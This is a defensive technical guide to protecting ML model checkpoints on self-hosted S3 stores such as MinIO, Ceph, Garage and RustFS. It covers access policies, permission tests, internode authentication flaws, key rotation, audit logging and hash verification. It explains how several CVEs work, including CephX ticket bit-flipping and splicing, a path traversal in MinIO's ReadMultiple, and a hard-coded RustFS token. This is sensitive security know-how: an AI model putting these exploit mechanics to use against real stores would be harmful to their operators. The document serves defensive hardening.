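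| No deletion for 30 days | Object lock | Object lock | Object lock | Copies that trainers can't reach |
| No outside requests | Deny, if RGW sees real addresses | Firewall | Firewall | Firewall |

On Garage, a separate program can copy each new checkpoint to a second bucket that trainers have no key for. Evaluators read from that bucket, and only the copying program can write to it. The program must give every copy a new name and keep it for 30 days. Someone who steals a trainer's key can still destroy the newest checkpoint before the program copies it.

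### Testing with 24 requests

Garage's compatibility table (2022) includes a warning from its developers: "For any serious decision, you must make your own tests." A small test of this policy uses 24 requests, one for each combination of four identities and six actions. Writing down the expected results first prevents people from explaining away surprising ones.

| Action | Trainer, training node | Evaluator, training node | Trainer's key, office | No key, training node |
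|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the bucket | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Download an object | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Upload an object | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Delete an object | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Delete a batch | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Replace the bucket policy | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The test needs a separate bucket, here called `policy-test`, with the same policy except for the bucket's name. A lock of one day lets someone clean up afterwards. An administrator first uploads `read.bin`, `delete.bin` and `batch.bin`. These commands then send all six requests as the trainer:

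```
WHO="--profile trainer"     # use --no-sign-request for "no key"

run() {
  aws s3api "$@" --bucket policy-test $WHO \
    --endpoint-url https://store.example:9000
  echo "exit code: $?"
}

run list-objects-v2
run get-object --key read.bin out.bin
run put-object --key "new-$(date +%s)" --body small.bin
run delete-object --key delete.bin
run delete-objects --delete 'Objects=[{Key=batch.bin}]'
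run put-bucket-policy --policy file://current-policy.json
```

The last command submits the policy already in force, so it does no harm if it unexpectedly succeeds. The administrator should replace any deleted file before testing the next identity, because S3 can return success when a client deletes an object that doesn't exist.

A refused request should normally return `AccessDenied`. An error about the signature or a missing file means that something else stopped the request, so the result doesn't show whether the policy works. Batch deletion can return status 200 even when the server refuses to delete files, with the refusals listed in the reply, so the reliable check is whether `batch.bin` still exists.

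If a firewall blocks the office computer, its six requests will time out. These timeouts satisfy the requirement but don't test the policy's network clause. Testing the clause requires temporarily opening the firewall to one computer outside the permitted range.

The `NobodyDeletes` clause also needs an extra test, because none of the four identities has permission to delete, so their requests would fail even if the store ignored the clause. To test the Deny, the administrator can try to delete an object as a temporary user with `s3:*` on the test bucket. The administrator can then remove the Deny and try to delete a specific object version as the same user, which the lock should prevent.

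One upload should also be large enough that the client sends it in parts, as it would a real checkpoint. `aws s3 cp` normally does this with a 20 MB file.

The whole test needs repeating after every upgrade. It also needs repeating after a restart and after a configuration reload, because some SeaweedFS policies have stopped working only after a reload. SeaweedFS's *Commit Graph* records another fix to how the server enforced users' policies after reloading them.

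### What compatibility suites miss

Ceph's s3-tests suite covers bucket policies, ACLs, public-access blocks, object lock and parts of Amazon's identity interface. Running it is a good way to find out whether a store supports a feature at all before writing a policy that depends on that feature.

A pass is weaker evidence because the suite creates its own users and buckets, so it doesn't test the organisation's policies or whether its proxy forwards the right addresses. The suite also mostly checks features that Amazon supports. It can't cover every unsupported key that someone might copy into a policy, or every way a store might mishandle one.

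SeaweedFS's developers found similar gaps in their own tests. The tests missed the group-policy failure because none reloaded the configuration after creating a group. For multipart uploads, the code contained the correct rule, but the server evaluated policies with a different function, so a test of the correct function would have passed while real uploads failed.

### Whether a smaller permission model is safer

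Garage's permissions are much easier to review than Amazon's. A key has up to three permissions on a bucket, so there are only eight possible combinations. A site with 20 keys and five buckets has 100 key-bucket pairs, which one person can check in an afternoon. Garage has no conditions to ignore and no bucket policies that can override a user's policy.

The SeaweedFS bugs support this argument, because several arose where the server had two code paths for the same decision and only one enforced the rule. Garage's developers have fewer such paths to keep consistent, though its short list of published flaws is weak evidence that they have done so.

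Some useful access rules are impossible in Garage's smaller permission model. Garage can't let a trainer write without also letting it delete, and it has no object lock to limit the damage. An organisation can add a copying program and a second bucket, but it then has to secure that program and make sure it keeps running. The store's own tests can't check this added setup.

For checkpoints, being able to grant write access without delete access is worth the extra complexity on most sites, because every training node holds a key that can write. Garage is a reasonable choice if the site already copies checkpoints promptly to storage that the training nodes can't change.

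An organisation that uses Ceph, MinIO or SeaweedFS can still keep its policies small by naming users explicitly, avoiding conditions where a firewall does the same job, and using object lock for retention. This removes many chances to misread a policy, but the code for unused features remains in the server. SeaweedFS's ACL flaw, for example, was present whether or not the organisation used ACLs.

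## Protecting the traffic between storage nodes

Access policies apply only to requests that arrive through the S3 interface. When a client asks a MinIO cluster for a checkpoint, the server that receives the request checks the signature and the policies, then collects pieces of the file from the other servers' drives. Those servers check only that the request came from a member of the cluster. Anyone who can impersonate a member can therefore read every checkpoint, and may be able to delete data that object lock should protect.

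Ceph has a similar layer beneath its S3 gateway, RGW. RGW manages its own S3 users but connects to the storage cluster as a single cluster user, as Red Hat's *Chapter 7. Ceph user management* explains. Someone with the key of another cluster user that has enough permissions can read the same data without going through RGW.

### MinIO's root password is also a signing key

MinIO servers identify themselves to each other with a JWT. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-42600*, this token contains the root user's name and is valid only with an HMAC made from the root password. Every server in the cluster has the password, so each can create tokens and check those from other servers. Anyone else who knows the password can also create valid tokens.

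Disabling the root account through the `root_access` setting doesn't change this, because the servers still need the password to communicate.

Someone who can listen to unencrypted internode traffic can copy a token and use it instead of the password. They can also test guesses of the root password against the token on their own computer, where no rate limit applies. A long random password prevents this guessing, but the attacker can still copy and use the token.

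### Reading files outside MinIO's drives

CVE-2026-42600 let anyone with a valid node token read files unrelated to the object store. The flaw was in `ReadMultiple`, a function MinIO added in July 2022 so that one server could request several files from another.

A `ReadMultiple` request named a bucket and some files, and the receiving server added those names to the path of one of its drives. The server didn't reject `..`, which means "the directory above", so a request could reach files outside the drive, elsewhere on the machine. MinIO's general check for `..` covered only URLs and form fields, and these names were in the request's body. Similar functions had a second check of their own, but `ReadMultiple` didn't.

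The flaw affects only clusters, because a standalone server doesn't offer the function. The files an attacker could read depended on the account that MinIO ran under. With an ordinary account, the attacker could read only files that the account owned, because MinIO opened files with a Linux option reserved for the owner or a privileged process. Those files could still include the server's TLS private key and encryption keys.

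In a container running as root, the attacker could read password files and Kubernetes access tokens. A container can normally access only its own files and those the host has mounted into it, so the advisory's description of this as access to the whole host is too broad for most containers.

MinIO removed the function from AIStor on 23 October 2024, about 18 months before the advisory. The open-source server kept it, although SILO's *CVE-2026-42600* reports that no MinIO code had used it since September 2024. SILO deleted the function in its 18 June 2026 release.

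The advisory lists a release from 7 September 2025 as the last open-source version, but MinIO published another on 15 October. An administrator could wrongly conclude that the October release is safe. It almost certainly contains the same function, because SILO inherited that function from MinIO's code.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the flaw, and the security company Doyensec reviewed the finding. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio* (2026) marks the original report as withdrawn on 19 August but gives no reason. The flaw is still worth taking seriously, because MinIO's advisory is still published and SILO's developers found the same missing check in the code.

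### Whether the flaw deserves its moderate score

GitLab's *CVE-2026-42600* (2026) rates the flaw 4.9 out of 10 under CVSS 3.1 and 6.9 under CVSS 4.0. The low score is reasonable because an attacker with the root password can already copy or delete every checkpoint and create new administrators. For an organisation that worries mainly about its weights, the flaw adds little to the harm such an attacker can already do.

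Files on the host may help an attacker get into other systems. A stolen TLS key could let an attacker impersonate the store to training nodes, and a Kubernetes token could give them access to the compute cluster. These secrets keep working after the organisation changes the root password.

The 4.9 score also depends on a debatable choice of scope, the CVSS 3.1 input for whether a flaw affects anything outside the vulnerable program's own authority. GitLab's entry sets scope to "unchanged", though the host's password file is hardly under MinIO's authority. Switching only that input to "changed" raises the score to 6.8.

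The score is also based on the root password being hard to get, which isn't true of a cluster that still uses `minioadmin` or never replaced a password exposed by the 2023 leak. MinIO added `ReadMultiple` five days before fixing an older flaw that also let a holder of the root credential read host files, so every open-source release since July 2020 has had at least one of the two flaws when running as a cluster.

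The moderate score is fair for a cluster whose random root password never leaves the storage servers. If the servers run as root, or training scripts contain the root password, the flaw is much more urgent.

SILO's developers then examined the rest of MinIO's internode code. According to SILO's *SN-2026-002*, 36 kinds of request carry file paths, and MinIO's general check covered only nine of them. The developers found twelve more defects, all inherited from MinIO. An attacker with a node token could write files and delete directories outside the drives, or move MinIO's records of users and policies into an ordinary bucket and download them. Another defect made MinIO report a truncated piece of a file as healthy, so automatic repair skipped it.

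SILO fixed these defects in its release of 4 August 2026. In practice, the defects weaken the case for a low score, because CVE-2026-42600 covers only reading, while the same token also allows writing and deletion on an unpatched open-source server.

### How CephX tickets work

CephX is the protocol that Ceph's own programs use to authenticate to each other. Each program has a secret key, and the monitors (the daemons that keep track of the cluster's state) have a copy. A login goes roughly like this:

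1. The program proves to a monitor that it has its key.
2. The monitor gives it an encrypted ticket, which contains its identity and permissions.
3. The program presents the ticket to a storage daemon, which manages a drive.
4. The storage daemon decrypts the ticket and applies the permissions inside.

These service tickets last an hour by default, according to Ceph. The storage daemon relies on the ticket's contents, so the encryption has to prevent the holder from changing them, which it didn't do until August 2026.

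### Forged tickets in Ceph

CephX encrypted tickets with AES-128 in CBC mode but didn't authenticate them, so an attacker could set the `allow_all` field to true by changing a single bit in a service ticket. This flaw, CVE-2025-30156, has the same cause as the one that let attackers flip bits in the encrypted tokens of RGW's temporary credentials. According to Ceph's description, quoted in *Ceph patches four CVEs* by the Spanish IT company Everywan, the change gives the attacker administrator rights over the storage daemons, the managers and the file system's metadata servers. An attacker with those rights could read or replace any checkpoint, regardless of RGW's policies.

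A second method let an attacker forge a ticket for a privileged daemon. CBC combines the first block of a message with a starting value, the initialisation vector, which should be unpredictable and different each time. Ceph hard-coded this value, so the same text under the same key always produced the same encrypted blocks. The monitor also encrypted names the attacker chose. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-30156* (2026), the attacker could collect these blocks and splice them into a ticket for a storage daemon or a manager.

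McTaggart gives the flaw a score of 8.9 and compares it to a weakness that researchers described in 2004 in Kerberos 4, an older login protocol. The attacker needed one key, however limited, and access to a network that reached Ceph's daemons. The splicing method also required watching CephX traffic. OpenStack adds that an attacker might get a key from that traffic, so an untrusted machine that can watch the storage network is a risk even without its own key.

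Ceph replaced the old encryption with AES256-CTS-HMAC-SHA384-192, a scheme from RFC 8009 that Kerberos 5 also uses. It adds 128 random bits to each message, so identical messages no longer produce identical ciphertext, and an HMAC that reveals any change. Versions 19.2.6 and 20.2.4 support the new key type, called `aes256k`, but existing keys keep the old type until someone rotates them.

### One read permission exposed Ceph's stored secrets

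The monitors also keep a store of configuration keys, which contains some of the cluster's most sensitive secrets. CVE-2026-50152 let any CephX user with permission to read from the monitors (`mon 'allow r'`) fetch the whole store with one message. The code that handled client subscriptions to monitor updates didn't properly check who was allowed to see the store.

The store includes the passphrases for encrypted drives. In clusters installed with cephadm, Ceph's deployment tool, it also holds the SSH private key that cephadm uses to log in to every host. That key gives root access by default, so a read-only user could take over the whole cluster. The passphrases are less immediately useful because an attacker also needs the drives or copies of them, but they remain useful if the attacker later obtains a discarded drive.

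The permission is common. Ceph's documentation shows it on a sample key for a file-system client, and Everywan considers it the minimum for any client. A training node that mounts Ceph's file system would normally have such a key, while one that uses only S3 would not.

McTaggart scores the flaw 8.2, but OSV's *CVE-2026-50152* (2026) gives 9.1. The scores differ only because 8.2 is for an attacker who must be on an adjacent network, while 9.1 is for one who can connect from further away. If training nodes reach the monitors through a router, 9.1 is the more appropriate score. Ceph 19.2.6 and 20.2.4 fix the flaw, but the passphrases and SSH key it exposed still work after an upgrade.

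Ceph had a very similar problem in 2018. Fowler (2018), in *CVE-2018-14662 ceph*, reported that the documentation recommended `allow r` for clients, which also let them read the drives' encryption keys. Red Hat rated the flaw low severity. The key store has since become a much better target because it now also holds cephadm's SSH key.

Neither OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-30156* (2026) nor OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-50152* (2026) shows a listing in the KEV catalogue of flaws exploited in real attacks. However, according to Everywan, David Mohren of CLYSO has demonstrated an attack that uses the CephX ticket flaw to gain full administrative control of a cluster.

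### RustFS used the same token everywhere

RustFS servers called each other's functions through gRPC, a common system for requests between programs, and authenticated these calls with a token written into the public source code. Every installation had the same token, and operators couldn't change it, so anyone who could connect to a server could act as a storage node.

This flaw, CVE-2025-68926, has a severity score of 9.8, and the full advisory is in OSV's *GHSA-h956-rh7x-ppgj* (2025). The token gave access to more than 50 functions, including ones that read and write files, delete buckets and load users' credentials. The internode interface shared port 9000 with S3, so a firewall that let training jobs reach the store also let them reach these functions.

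The advisory lists more possible attacks than its tester carried out. The tester authenticated, read the server's configuration and got past the login check on a request for drive information, but didn't delete a bucket or read a checkpoint. The same check protected all of the functions, so there is little reason to doubt that the others were open too. The test ran against a Docker installation on one machine, so small deployments weren't necessarily safe.

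A quick check could easily have missed the problem, because the server refused requests with no token or a wrong one. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68926* (2025) lists RustFS versions from 1.0.0-alpha.13 up to, but not including, alpha.78 as affected. Anyone still running one should move to the production release and set the separate internode secret that RustFS now supports.

### Which protections would have worked

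Upgrading fixes three of these flaws, but CVE-2025-30156 remains until Ceph's keys also change to the `aes256k` type. Other measures would have limited who could use the flaws:

| Measure | MinIO, CVE-2026-42600 | Ceph, CVE-2025-30156 | Ceph, CVE-2026-50152 | RustFS, CVE-2025-68926 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep compute nodes away from internode interfaces | Blocks attacks from those nodes | Blocks attacks from those nodes | Blocks attacks from those nodes | Blocks attacks from those nodes |
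| Encrypt internode traffic | Only stops token copying | Makes spying harder, but doesn't stop bit-flipping | No | No |
| Mutual TLS | Blocks anyone without a node's certificate | Not available | Not available | Blocks anyone without a node's certificate |
| Minimal CephX permissions | Not relevant | No | Only for keys that can't read from the monitors | Not relevant |
| Unprivileged service account | Limits which files are readable | No | No | No |

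None of the measures in the first three rows would have stopped an attacker who already controlled a storage server, because that server has to communicate with the others.

### Separating the networks

**On MinIO**, internode requests use the S3 port by default. The advisory recommends moving them to a separate interface with `--internode-port` and blocking that interface from client networks. Not every build may have this option, so it is worth checking first:

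```
minio server --help | grep internode
```

If the option is missing, a reverse proxy can separate the two kinds of request. MinIO's internode paths start with `/minio/`, which can't be a bucket's name. In nginx, these rules allow health checks and refuse everything else under that path:

```
location /minio/health/ { proxy_pass https://minio_nodes; }
location /minio/        { return 403; }
```

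They also block administrative commands, so administrators need another route, such as a management network. The firewall should let only the proxy, the storage servers and that management network connect to port 9000.

**RustFS** needs a proxy for the same reason, with a rule that refuses paths starting with `/node_service.NodeService/`.

**On Ceph**, the firewall can block training nodes that use only S3 from reaching the monitors and the other daemons. The monitors listen on ports 3300 and 6789, according to Ceph's *Messenger v2*, and the other daemons use ports from 6800 upwards.

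Ceph's `cluster_network` setting only moves traffic between storage daemons to a second network. The monitors stay on the "public" network with the clients, so the setting alone would not have blocked either Ceph flaw.

Nodes that mount Ceph's file system directly need to reach the monitors, so that access can't be blocked. According to OpenStack's notice, tenants who mount the file system with their own CephX keys could exploit the flaws, but virtual machines whose host handles the storage connection don't have a key. Using S3 or an NFS gateway keeps CephX keys off the training nodes.

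This loop, run from a training node, shows which ports are reachable:

```
for host in store1 store2 store3; do
  for port in 3300 6789 6800 9000; do
    nc -zvw2 "$host" "$port"
  done
done
```

On a store set up as above, every connection should fail. The proxy or RGW should still answer on its own address.

### Encrypting traffic and checking certificates

HTTPS between a training node and RGW protects a checkpoint only as far as RGW. From there to the drives, Ceph by default checks messages for damage but doesn't encrypt them, so someone listening on the storage network can copy the weights. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Encryption and Key Management* describes a "secure" mode that encrypts everything after the login. These lines in Ceph's configuration file turn it on:

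```
[global]
ms_cluster_mode = secure
ms_service_mode = secure
ms_client_mode = secure
```

Secure mode works only with the newer protocol, on port 3300, so the older protocol should be turned off once no client needs it. Secure mode wouldn't have prevented attacks using CVE-2025-30156, because connections start unencrypted and an attacker can alter their own ticket without watching anyone else's traffic. It also doesn't stop attacks using CVE-2026-50152, in which the attacker sends an ordinary message over their own connection.

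On MinIO, TLS between the servers stops an eavesdropper from copying a node token, but someone who knows the root password can still make one.

With mutual TLS, both sides have to present a certificate, so a server can refuse a client that has a valid token but no node certificate. SeaweedFS offers mutual TLS for its gRPC traffic, and on Kubernetes a service mesh (software that handles connections between containers) can add it to other stores. Where S3 and internode requests share a port, training jobs' certificates should not also count as node certificates, because every job could then still have exploited the RustFS flaw.

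### Reducing CephX permissions

The first step is to find out which keys exist. This command lists the clients with their monitor and storage permissions, without printing the keys:

```
ceph auth ls --format json | jq -r '.auth_dump[]
  | select(.entity | startswith("client."))
  | [.entity, .caps.mon, .caps.osd] | @tsv'
```

A client with `allow r`, `allow rw` or `allow *` in the last column and no restriction after it can read RGW's data directly. A key meant for one file system should be limited to that file system. The monitor permission can also be limited to a range of addresses, as Ceph's *User Management* shows. For a client called `client.train` and a file system called `training`, the command is:

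```
ceph auth caps client.train \
  mon 'allow r network 10.20.0.0/16' \
  mds 'allow rw' \
  osd 'allow rw tag cephfs data=training'
```

The command replaces all of the client's permissions, so any that are left out are removed. The address range would have stopped someone from reading the configuration store with a stolen key from outside the range, but not from a training node inside it. Narrow permissions wouldn't have stopped the forged tickets, because the attacker's aim was to change the permissions in the ticket. Deleting unused keys helps against both attacks, because any key could give an attacker a starting point.

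Ceph's documentation gives `chmod 644` as an example of appropriate permissions for the keyring file that holds the administrator's key, but that setting lets every user on the machine read the key. On a login node that researchers share, this would give all of them control of the cluster, so `chmod 600` is much safer. There is no reason to keep the administrator's key on a training node.

It is also worth confirming that CephX is on, because some administrators turn it off for speed or while troubleshooting. Both of these should print `cephx`:

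```
ceph config show osd.0 auth_cluster_required
ceph config show osd.0 auth_service_required
```

### Running the store without root

MinIO doesn't need root privileges to serve files. On an ordinary host it should run under its own account, and in Kubernetes the advisory recommends setting `runAsNonRoot: true` with a non-zero `runAsUser`. The new account must own the data directories, or the server won't be able to read its existing checkpoints. This shows which account a running server uses:

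```
ps -o user= -p "$(pidof -s minio)"
```

No other service should share that account, because CVE-2026-42600 exposed everything the account owned. If it is called `minio`, the following command lists its files on the system disk, assuming the data drives are mounted separately:

```
sudo find / -xdev -type f -user minio
```

An attacker could have used the flaw to read any private key in the list. Setting root as the key's owner and giving MinIO's group read permission should have prevented this, because `ReadMultiple` read files with an option that only a file's owner can use. MinIO could still have read the key normally.

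Running under an unprivileged account would have done little against the other three flaws. RustFS must be able to read and delete its stored data whatever account it runs under, and cephadm's SSH key gives direct access to the hosts.

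## Upgrading, rotating keys and checking stored checkpoints after a flaw

When an advisory affects a store, the safest order of work is to restrict access, save the logs, upgrade, replace keys, check the stored checkpoints, and then reopen the store. Doing these steps out of order can undo earlier work or destroy evidence:

| Mistake | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Upgrading before saving logs | New containers start with empty logs, and the old program is gone |
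| Replacing keys before upgrading | An attacker can steal the new keys through the same flaw |
| Checking data before replacing keys | Someone with an old key can alter a checkpoint after it passes |
| Reopening before checking data | A job resumes from an altered checkpoint and carries the change into later ones |

A leaked key is an exception if the software has no flaw. Disabling that key comes first.

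Restricting access at the firewall is better than switching the servers off, because a shutdown erases evidence such as running programs and open connections. Training jobs can save to local disks while access is restricted. Ceph 20.2.5 can also suspend a single bucket with `radosgw-admin bucket suspend`.

The restrictions may have to last for weeks. Ceph released fixes for four serious flaws on 19 August 2026. The next day, Everywan checked the public package repositories of Proxmox, a virtualisation platform that includes Ceph, and found neither fixed version. On 27 August, OSG (2026), a network of research computing sites, warned its members that Red Hat had deferred fixes for several supported versions. OSG advised sites without a fixed package to limit who can reach Ceph's monitors and to keep few CephX keys in circulation.

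The logs worth saving include gateway, proxy and firewall logs and the hosts' SSH login records. A list of current users, keys and policies is also useful for later comparison. The copies belong on a machine that can't be accessed with the store's administrator keys.

### Installing Ceph's August 2026 fixes

A Ceph deployment with several sites needs one change before the upgrade, because the older gateways synchronise data with requests that the fixed ones reject. Donnelly therefore tells operators to turn on `rgw_sigv4_insecure` before they begin and turn it off once every site has upgraded:

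```
ceph config set client.rgw rgw_sigv4_insecure true
# upgrade every site, then:
ceph config set client.rgw rgw_sigv4_insecure false
```

Each site needs both changes, and restarting the gateways after each change ensures they use the new value. Skipping the last command leaves the flaw in upload links open, even though the cluster's version number looks safe.

Anyone upgrading now should install a later version than the two August releases, which reject some legitimate uploads. Version 19.2.7 fixes this, as does 20.2.5, released on 2 November, which also strengthens CephX ticket checks, according to Weinstein (2026) in *v20.2.5 Tentacle released*.

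The 19.2 line (Squid) was due to reach the end of its support on 31 October, so its users also need to plan an upgrade. Weinstein (2026) warns in *v21.2.0 Umbrella released* that the newest line's containers need processors that support the `x86-64-v3` instruction set. Everywan advises against changing release lines while rotating keys. This is sensible, because doing both at once would make it hard to tell which change had caused a failure.

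### Replacing the CephX keys

Upgrading gives Ceph support for the new `aes256k` keys but leaves existing keys as they were. Cephadm replaces the daemons' keys automatically but not the clients' keys. Clusters that administrators installed from packages need the manual procedure, whose order matters:

| Step | What happens if it comes too early |
|---|---|
| Upgrade all daemons | |
| Rotate the monitors' key, then the other daemons' keys | An older daemon can't use its new key |
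| Issue new-style tickets with `ceph mon set auth_service_cipher aes256k` | An older daemon can't read the tickets |
| Create and test a backup administrator key, then rotate the main one | Without the backup, a mistake can lock administrators out |
| Upgrade clients, then rotate their keys | An older client can't log in |
| Refuse old keys with `ceph mon set auth_allowed_ciphers aes256k` | Anything that still has an old key loses access |

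Everywan considers the CephX flaw open until the last key changes. Rook's *CephX Keys and Rotation*, a guide for Ceph on Kubernetes, considers it closed much earlier, once the core daemons have new keys and issue new tickets. Rook's view is more convincing because the attack worked by altering tickets, and a client with an old key now gets a ticket it can't alter. OpenStack agrees with Rook. Changing the daemons' keys is therefore urgent, but changing the clients' keys can wait for compatible software, which Rook expects to take years at some large sites.

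Ceph reports six new health checks during this work. Two are errors, `AUTH_INSECURE_SERVICE_KEY_TYPE` and `AUTH_INSECURE_SERVICE_TICKETS`, which should clear once the daemons have new keys and tickets. The other four are warnings about old keys that clients still use, old keys that Ceph still accepts or can create, and the temporary keys that protect tickets. The temporary keys normally expire within two or three hours, so there is no need to delete them by hand.

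On-call staff should know about the errors beforehand, or they may mistake them for a failing cluster. Leaving the errors in place for weeks is also unwise. One user in *Ceph CVEs*, a forum thread that UweSauter started, warned that a cluster in an error state may postpone internal clean-up until its monitors run out of disk space, but wasn't sure that every kind of error does this.

Some of the test commands in Ceph's configuration guide have their expected results the wrong way round. For client keys, the guide gives `false` as the sign of success, but its command prints `false` while the warning is still active. An administrator who trusts it could refuse old keys too soon and lock clients out. This command lists the remaining old keys by name instead:

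```
ceph auth dump-keys --format json | jq -r '.data.secrets[]
  | select(.auth.key.type_str == "aes")
  | "\(.entity.type_str).\(.entity.id)"'
```

The list should be empty before the last step. If somebody locks the cluster, the monitors can start with a temporary setting, `mon_auth_emergency_allowed_ciphers`, that lets them accept old keys again.

Rebooting one storage server before continuing with the rest is a useful test of a key migration. In *Cephx Key Migration Procedure and Ceph 19.2 Squid Going EOL Soon*, a user replying to t.lamprecht had migrated a five-node cluster, which then reported good health. But whenever a server rebooted, its old storage keys returned and its storage daemons failed to start. The cause was probably a second copy of each key, stored in a label on the drive. Ceph's guide says this copy may also need updating.

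### Why clients need upgrading before their keys change

This step applies to machines with a CephX key, including hosts that store virtual machine disks on Ceph. Training nodes that use only S3 don't need it.

OpenStack tells operators to upgrade the Ceph client software on every server before they rotate its key. An older client can't use an `aes256k` key, so it would lose access to its storage the next time it had to log in. Clients built into the Linux kernel need kernel version 7.0 or a distribution's backport. Rook raises the minimum to 7.2 for systems that enforce FIPS, the US government's cryptography standard.

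A running virtual machine keeps using the key it loaded at startup. After the host has the new key, each virtual machine must also restart or move to another host by live migration, which starts a new process that loads the new key.

A disk may keep working after its key has become useless, because by default a client's ticket from the monitors lasts 72 hours and its tickets for storage daemons last one hour. OpenStack expects operators to have hours, not days, to switch their clients. T.lamprecht, who works for Proxmox, warns that failures can start anywhere from minutes to days after a rotation. A successful test just after the rotation is therefore weak evidence that clients will keep working, and it is safer to plan for the shorter time.

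OpenStack also describes a slower method that avoids the deadline. The operator creates a second CephX user with a new key, moves clients to it one at a time, and then deletes the first user. This suits long training runs because each job can change keys at a planned stop. But the old key works until the first user is deleted, so this method is a poor choice if somebody has stolen that key.

### Replacing the other secrets that Ceph's monitors held

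The flaw in the monitors' key store exposed secrets unrelated to the new key type. The most urgent one to rotate is cephadm's SSH key.

The SSH key should be replaced after the upgrade, unless clients with read permission can no longer reach the monitors. Cephadm keeps the new private key in the same store as the old one, so on an unpatched cluster any of those clients could fetch it too. Everywan instead recommends replacing the key immediately because this doesn't depend on the upgrade.

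After generating a new key pair, an administrator adds the new public key to every host and then runs:

```
ceph cephadm set-priv-key -i new-key
ceph cephadm set-pub-key -i new-key.pub
ceph cephadm check-host store1
```

If the check succeeds on every host, the administrator removes the old public key from each host's `authorized_keys` file. A stolen copy of the matching private key keeps working until then.

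When Ceph released the fixes, it had no established process for replacing the other secrets in the store. Donnelly promised formal guidance and asked operators to assess their own exposure in the meantime. `ceph config-key ls` lists the names of the stored items, which can include dashboard secrets, gateway credentials and the passphrases of encrypted drives. Operators can usually change passwords for other services within those services, but drive passphrases are harder to change.

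The later Ceph 21.2.0 release can rotate daemon keys during an upgrade and lets cephadm renew more of its services' certificates. Proxmox has added an option for the CephX keys that hosts use to fetch drive passphrases. None of these features changes a drive's passphrase, so it is worth checking Ceph's page on CVE-2026-50152 for the promised guidance before trying a workaround.

Changing only the passphrase may not be enough. Ceph encrypts drives with LUKS, Linux's disk encryption system, in which the passphrase unlocks a master key stored in the drive's header. Someone who has the old passphrase and a copy of the old header can still decrypt the drive. A more thorough fix is to erase and recreate each encrypted drive in turn, letting Ceph restore its data from the other drives before moving to the next. This puts a heavy load on the cluster and is most worthwhile if an attacker might have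 copied a drive or could obtain a discarded one.

The RGW token flaw may also have exposed S3 keys, because an RGW administrator can read other users' secret keys. If untrusted people held temporary credentials before the upgrade, every S3 user needs a new key.

### What the logs record

MinIO and RGW can both keep a detailed record of each request, but neither does so by default.

MinIO sends its audit log to a web address or a Kafka message queue once an administrator has set a destination. An entry contains the time, the operation, the bucket and object, the client's address, the access key ID, the result and the number of bytes transferred. It also includes the request's headers. These settings turn it on:

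```
MINIO_AUDIT_WEBHOOK_ENABLE_PRIMARY=on
MINIO_AUDIT_WEBHOOK_ENDPOINT_PRIMARY=https://logs.example/minio
```

RGW's operation log contains similar details about the user, request and result, but not a full copy of the headers. Its ordinary log usually has a shorter line for each request, which may be all that exists for the period before an advisory. These commands turn on the detailed log and write it to a file:

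```
ceph config set client.rgw rgw_enable_ops_log true
ceph config set client.rgw rgw_ops_log_file_path \
  /var/log/ceph/rgw-ops.log
```

The gateways should restart afterwards, and another program should copy the file to a different machine. To test either product's logging, an administrator can upload a file, download it and create a temporary key through the administration interface, then look for all three events. RGW's operation log may not cover the administration interface. Creating a key by running `radosgw-admin` on a host won't appear as a request, so comparing today's list of keys with the saved one is more reliable than checking the log.

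MITRE's *Data from Cloud Storage* (2019), an entry in its catalogue of attack techniques, suggests looking for a spike in downloads by a new user or role, followed by transfers to outside addresses. A thief with a stolen evaluation key would appear as an existing user, so the search should also flag existing users who depart from their normal behaviour, such as an evaluation job that usually reads one checkpoint a day but reads 50 in a night.

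The total bytes and the number of different checkpoints downloaded with each key are better measures than the number of requests, because clients download large files in pieces. With 8 MB pieces, one 980 GB checkpoint takes about 120,000 requests.

Training jobs write each checkpoint once, so a second upload under the same name needs an explanation. An upload when no job was running also needs one. Other suspicious signs are changes to a bucket's policy, versioning or lifecycle rules, and new users or access keys that nobody requested.

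### Attacks that look like normal use

Many of the flaws in these products leave no failed login or malformed request in the log. Some leave no S3 request at all:

| Attack | What the request log shows | A better clue |
|---|---|---|
| Using a root password from MinIO's 2023 leak, or a secret from Versity's LDAP flaw | Correctly signed requests from a real user | An address that user has never used |
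| Forging an upload to MinIO (CVE-2026-41145) | An upload by the user whose ID the attacker borrowed | Unsigned-trailer format with credentials in the query string |
| Forging an archive upload to MinIO (CVE-2026-40344) | An upload by the user whose ID the attacker borrowed | An unpacked archive, which training jobs rarely send |
| Altering an RGW session token | Requests with a valid temporary credential | Administrative actions by an ordinary job's role |
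| Adding headers to a Ceph upload link | A normal upload through the link | Unexpected access settings on the object |
| Forging a CephX ticket | Nothing | Connections to storage daemons from unexpected machines |
| Stealing cephadm's SSH key | Nothing | SSH logins from machines that don't run Ceph's managers |

In the two MinIO forgeries, the log attributes the forged requests to the owner of the access key ID instead of the attacker. The owner may have done nothing, so investigators should check where the requests came from before blaming them.

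That combination is unusually strong evidence of an attack using CVE-2026-41145, because ordinary clients don't send it. MinIO's audit log records both details, but only if it was turned on before the attack. When logs are missing or ambiguous, the remaining evidence is in the checkpoints.

### Comparing checkpoints with trusted hashes

The most direct check is to hash each stored checkpoint and compare the result with a hash that somebody recorded before the upload and kept outside the store. The training node can calculate it from the local file:

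```
sha256sum step-9000.ckpt
```

After a flaw, a clean machine can calculate the hash of the stored copy without saving it to disk:

```
aws s3 cp s3://checkpoints/step-9000.ckpt - \
  --endpoint-url https://store.example:9000 | sha256sum
```

This also avoids loading the checkpoint, which could run an attacker's code.

If a checkpoint has many files, the record should list them all, so that a missing or extra file is obvious. The record must be stored where a training job's key can't be used to change it. For example, the job could send each hash to a service that accepts new entries but never edits old ones.

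A digital signature also works, because only the holder of the private key can sign a changed list of hashes. But if the key is on the training node, an intruder there can sign an altered checkpoint. Having a separate machine sign the hashes as they arrive is safer. Neither method detects changes an intruder made on the training node before it calculated the hash.

The ETag, an identifier that the store returns for each object, can't replace these records. For a small unencrypted upload, it is usually the MD5 hash of the data. For a large upload, the store usually hashes each part, hashes those hashes together, and appends the number of parts.

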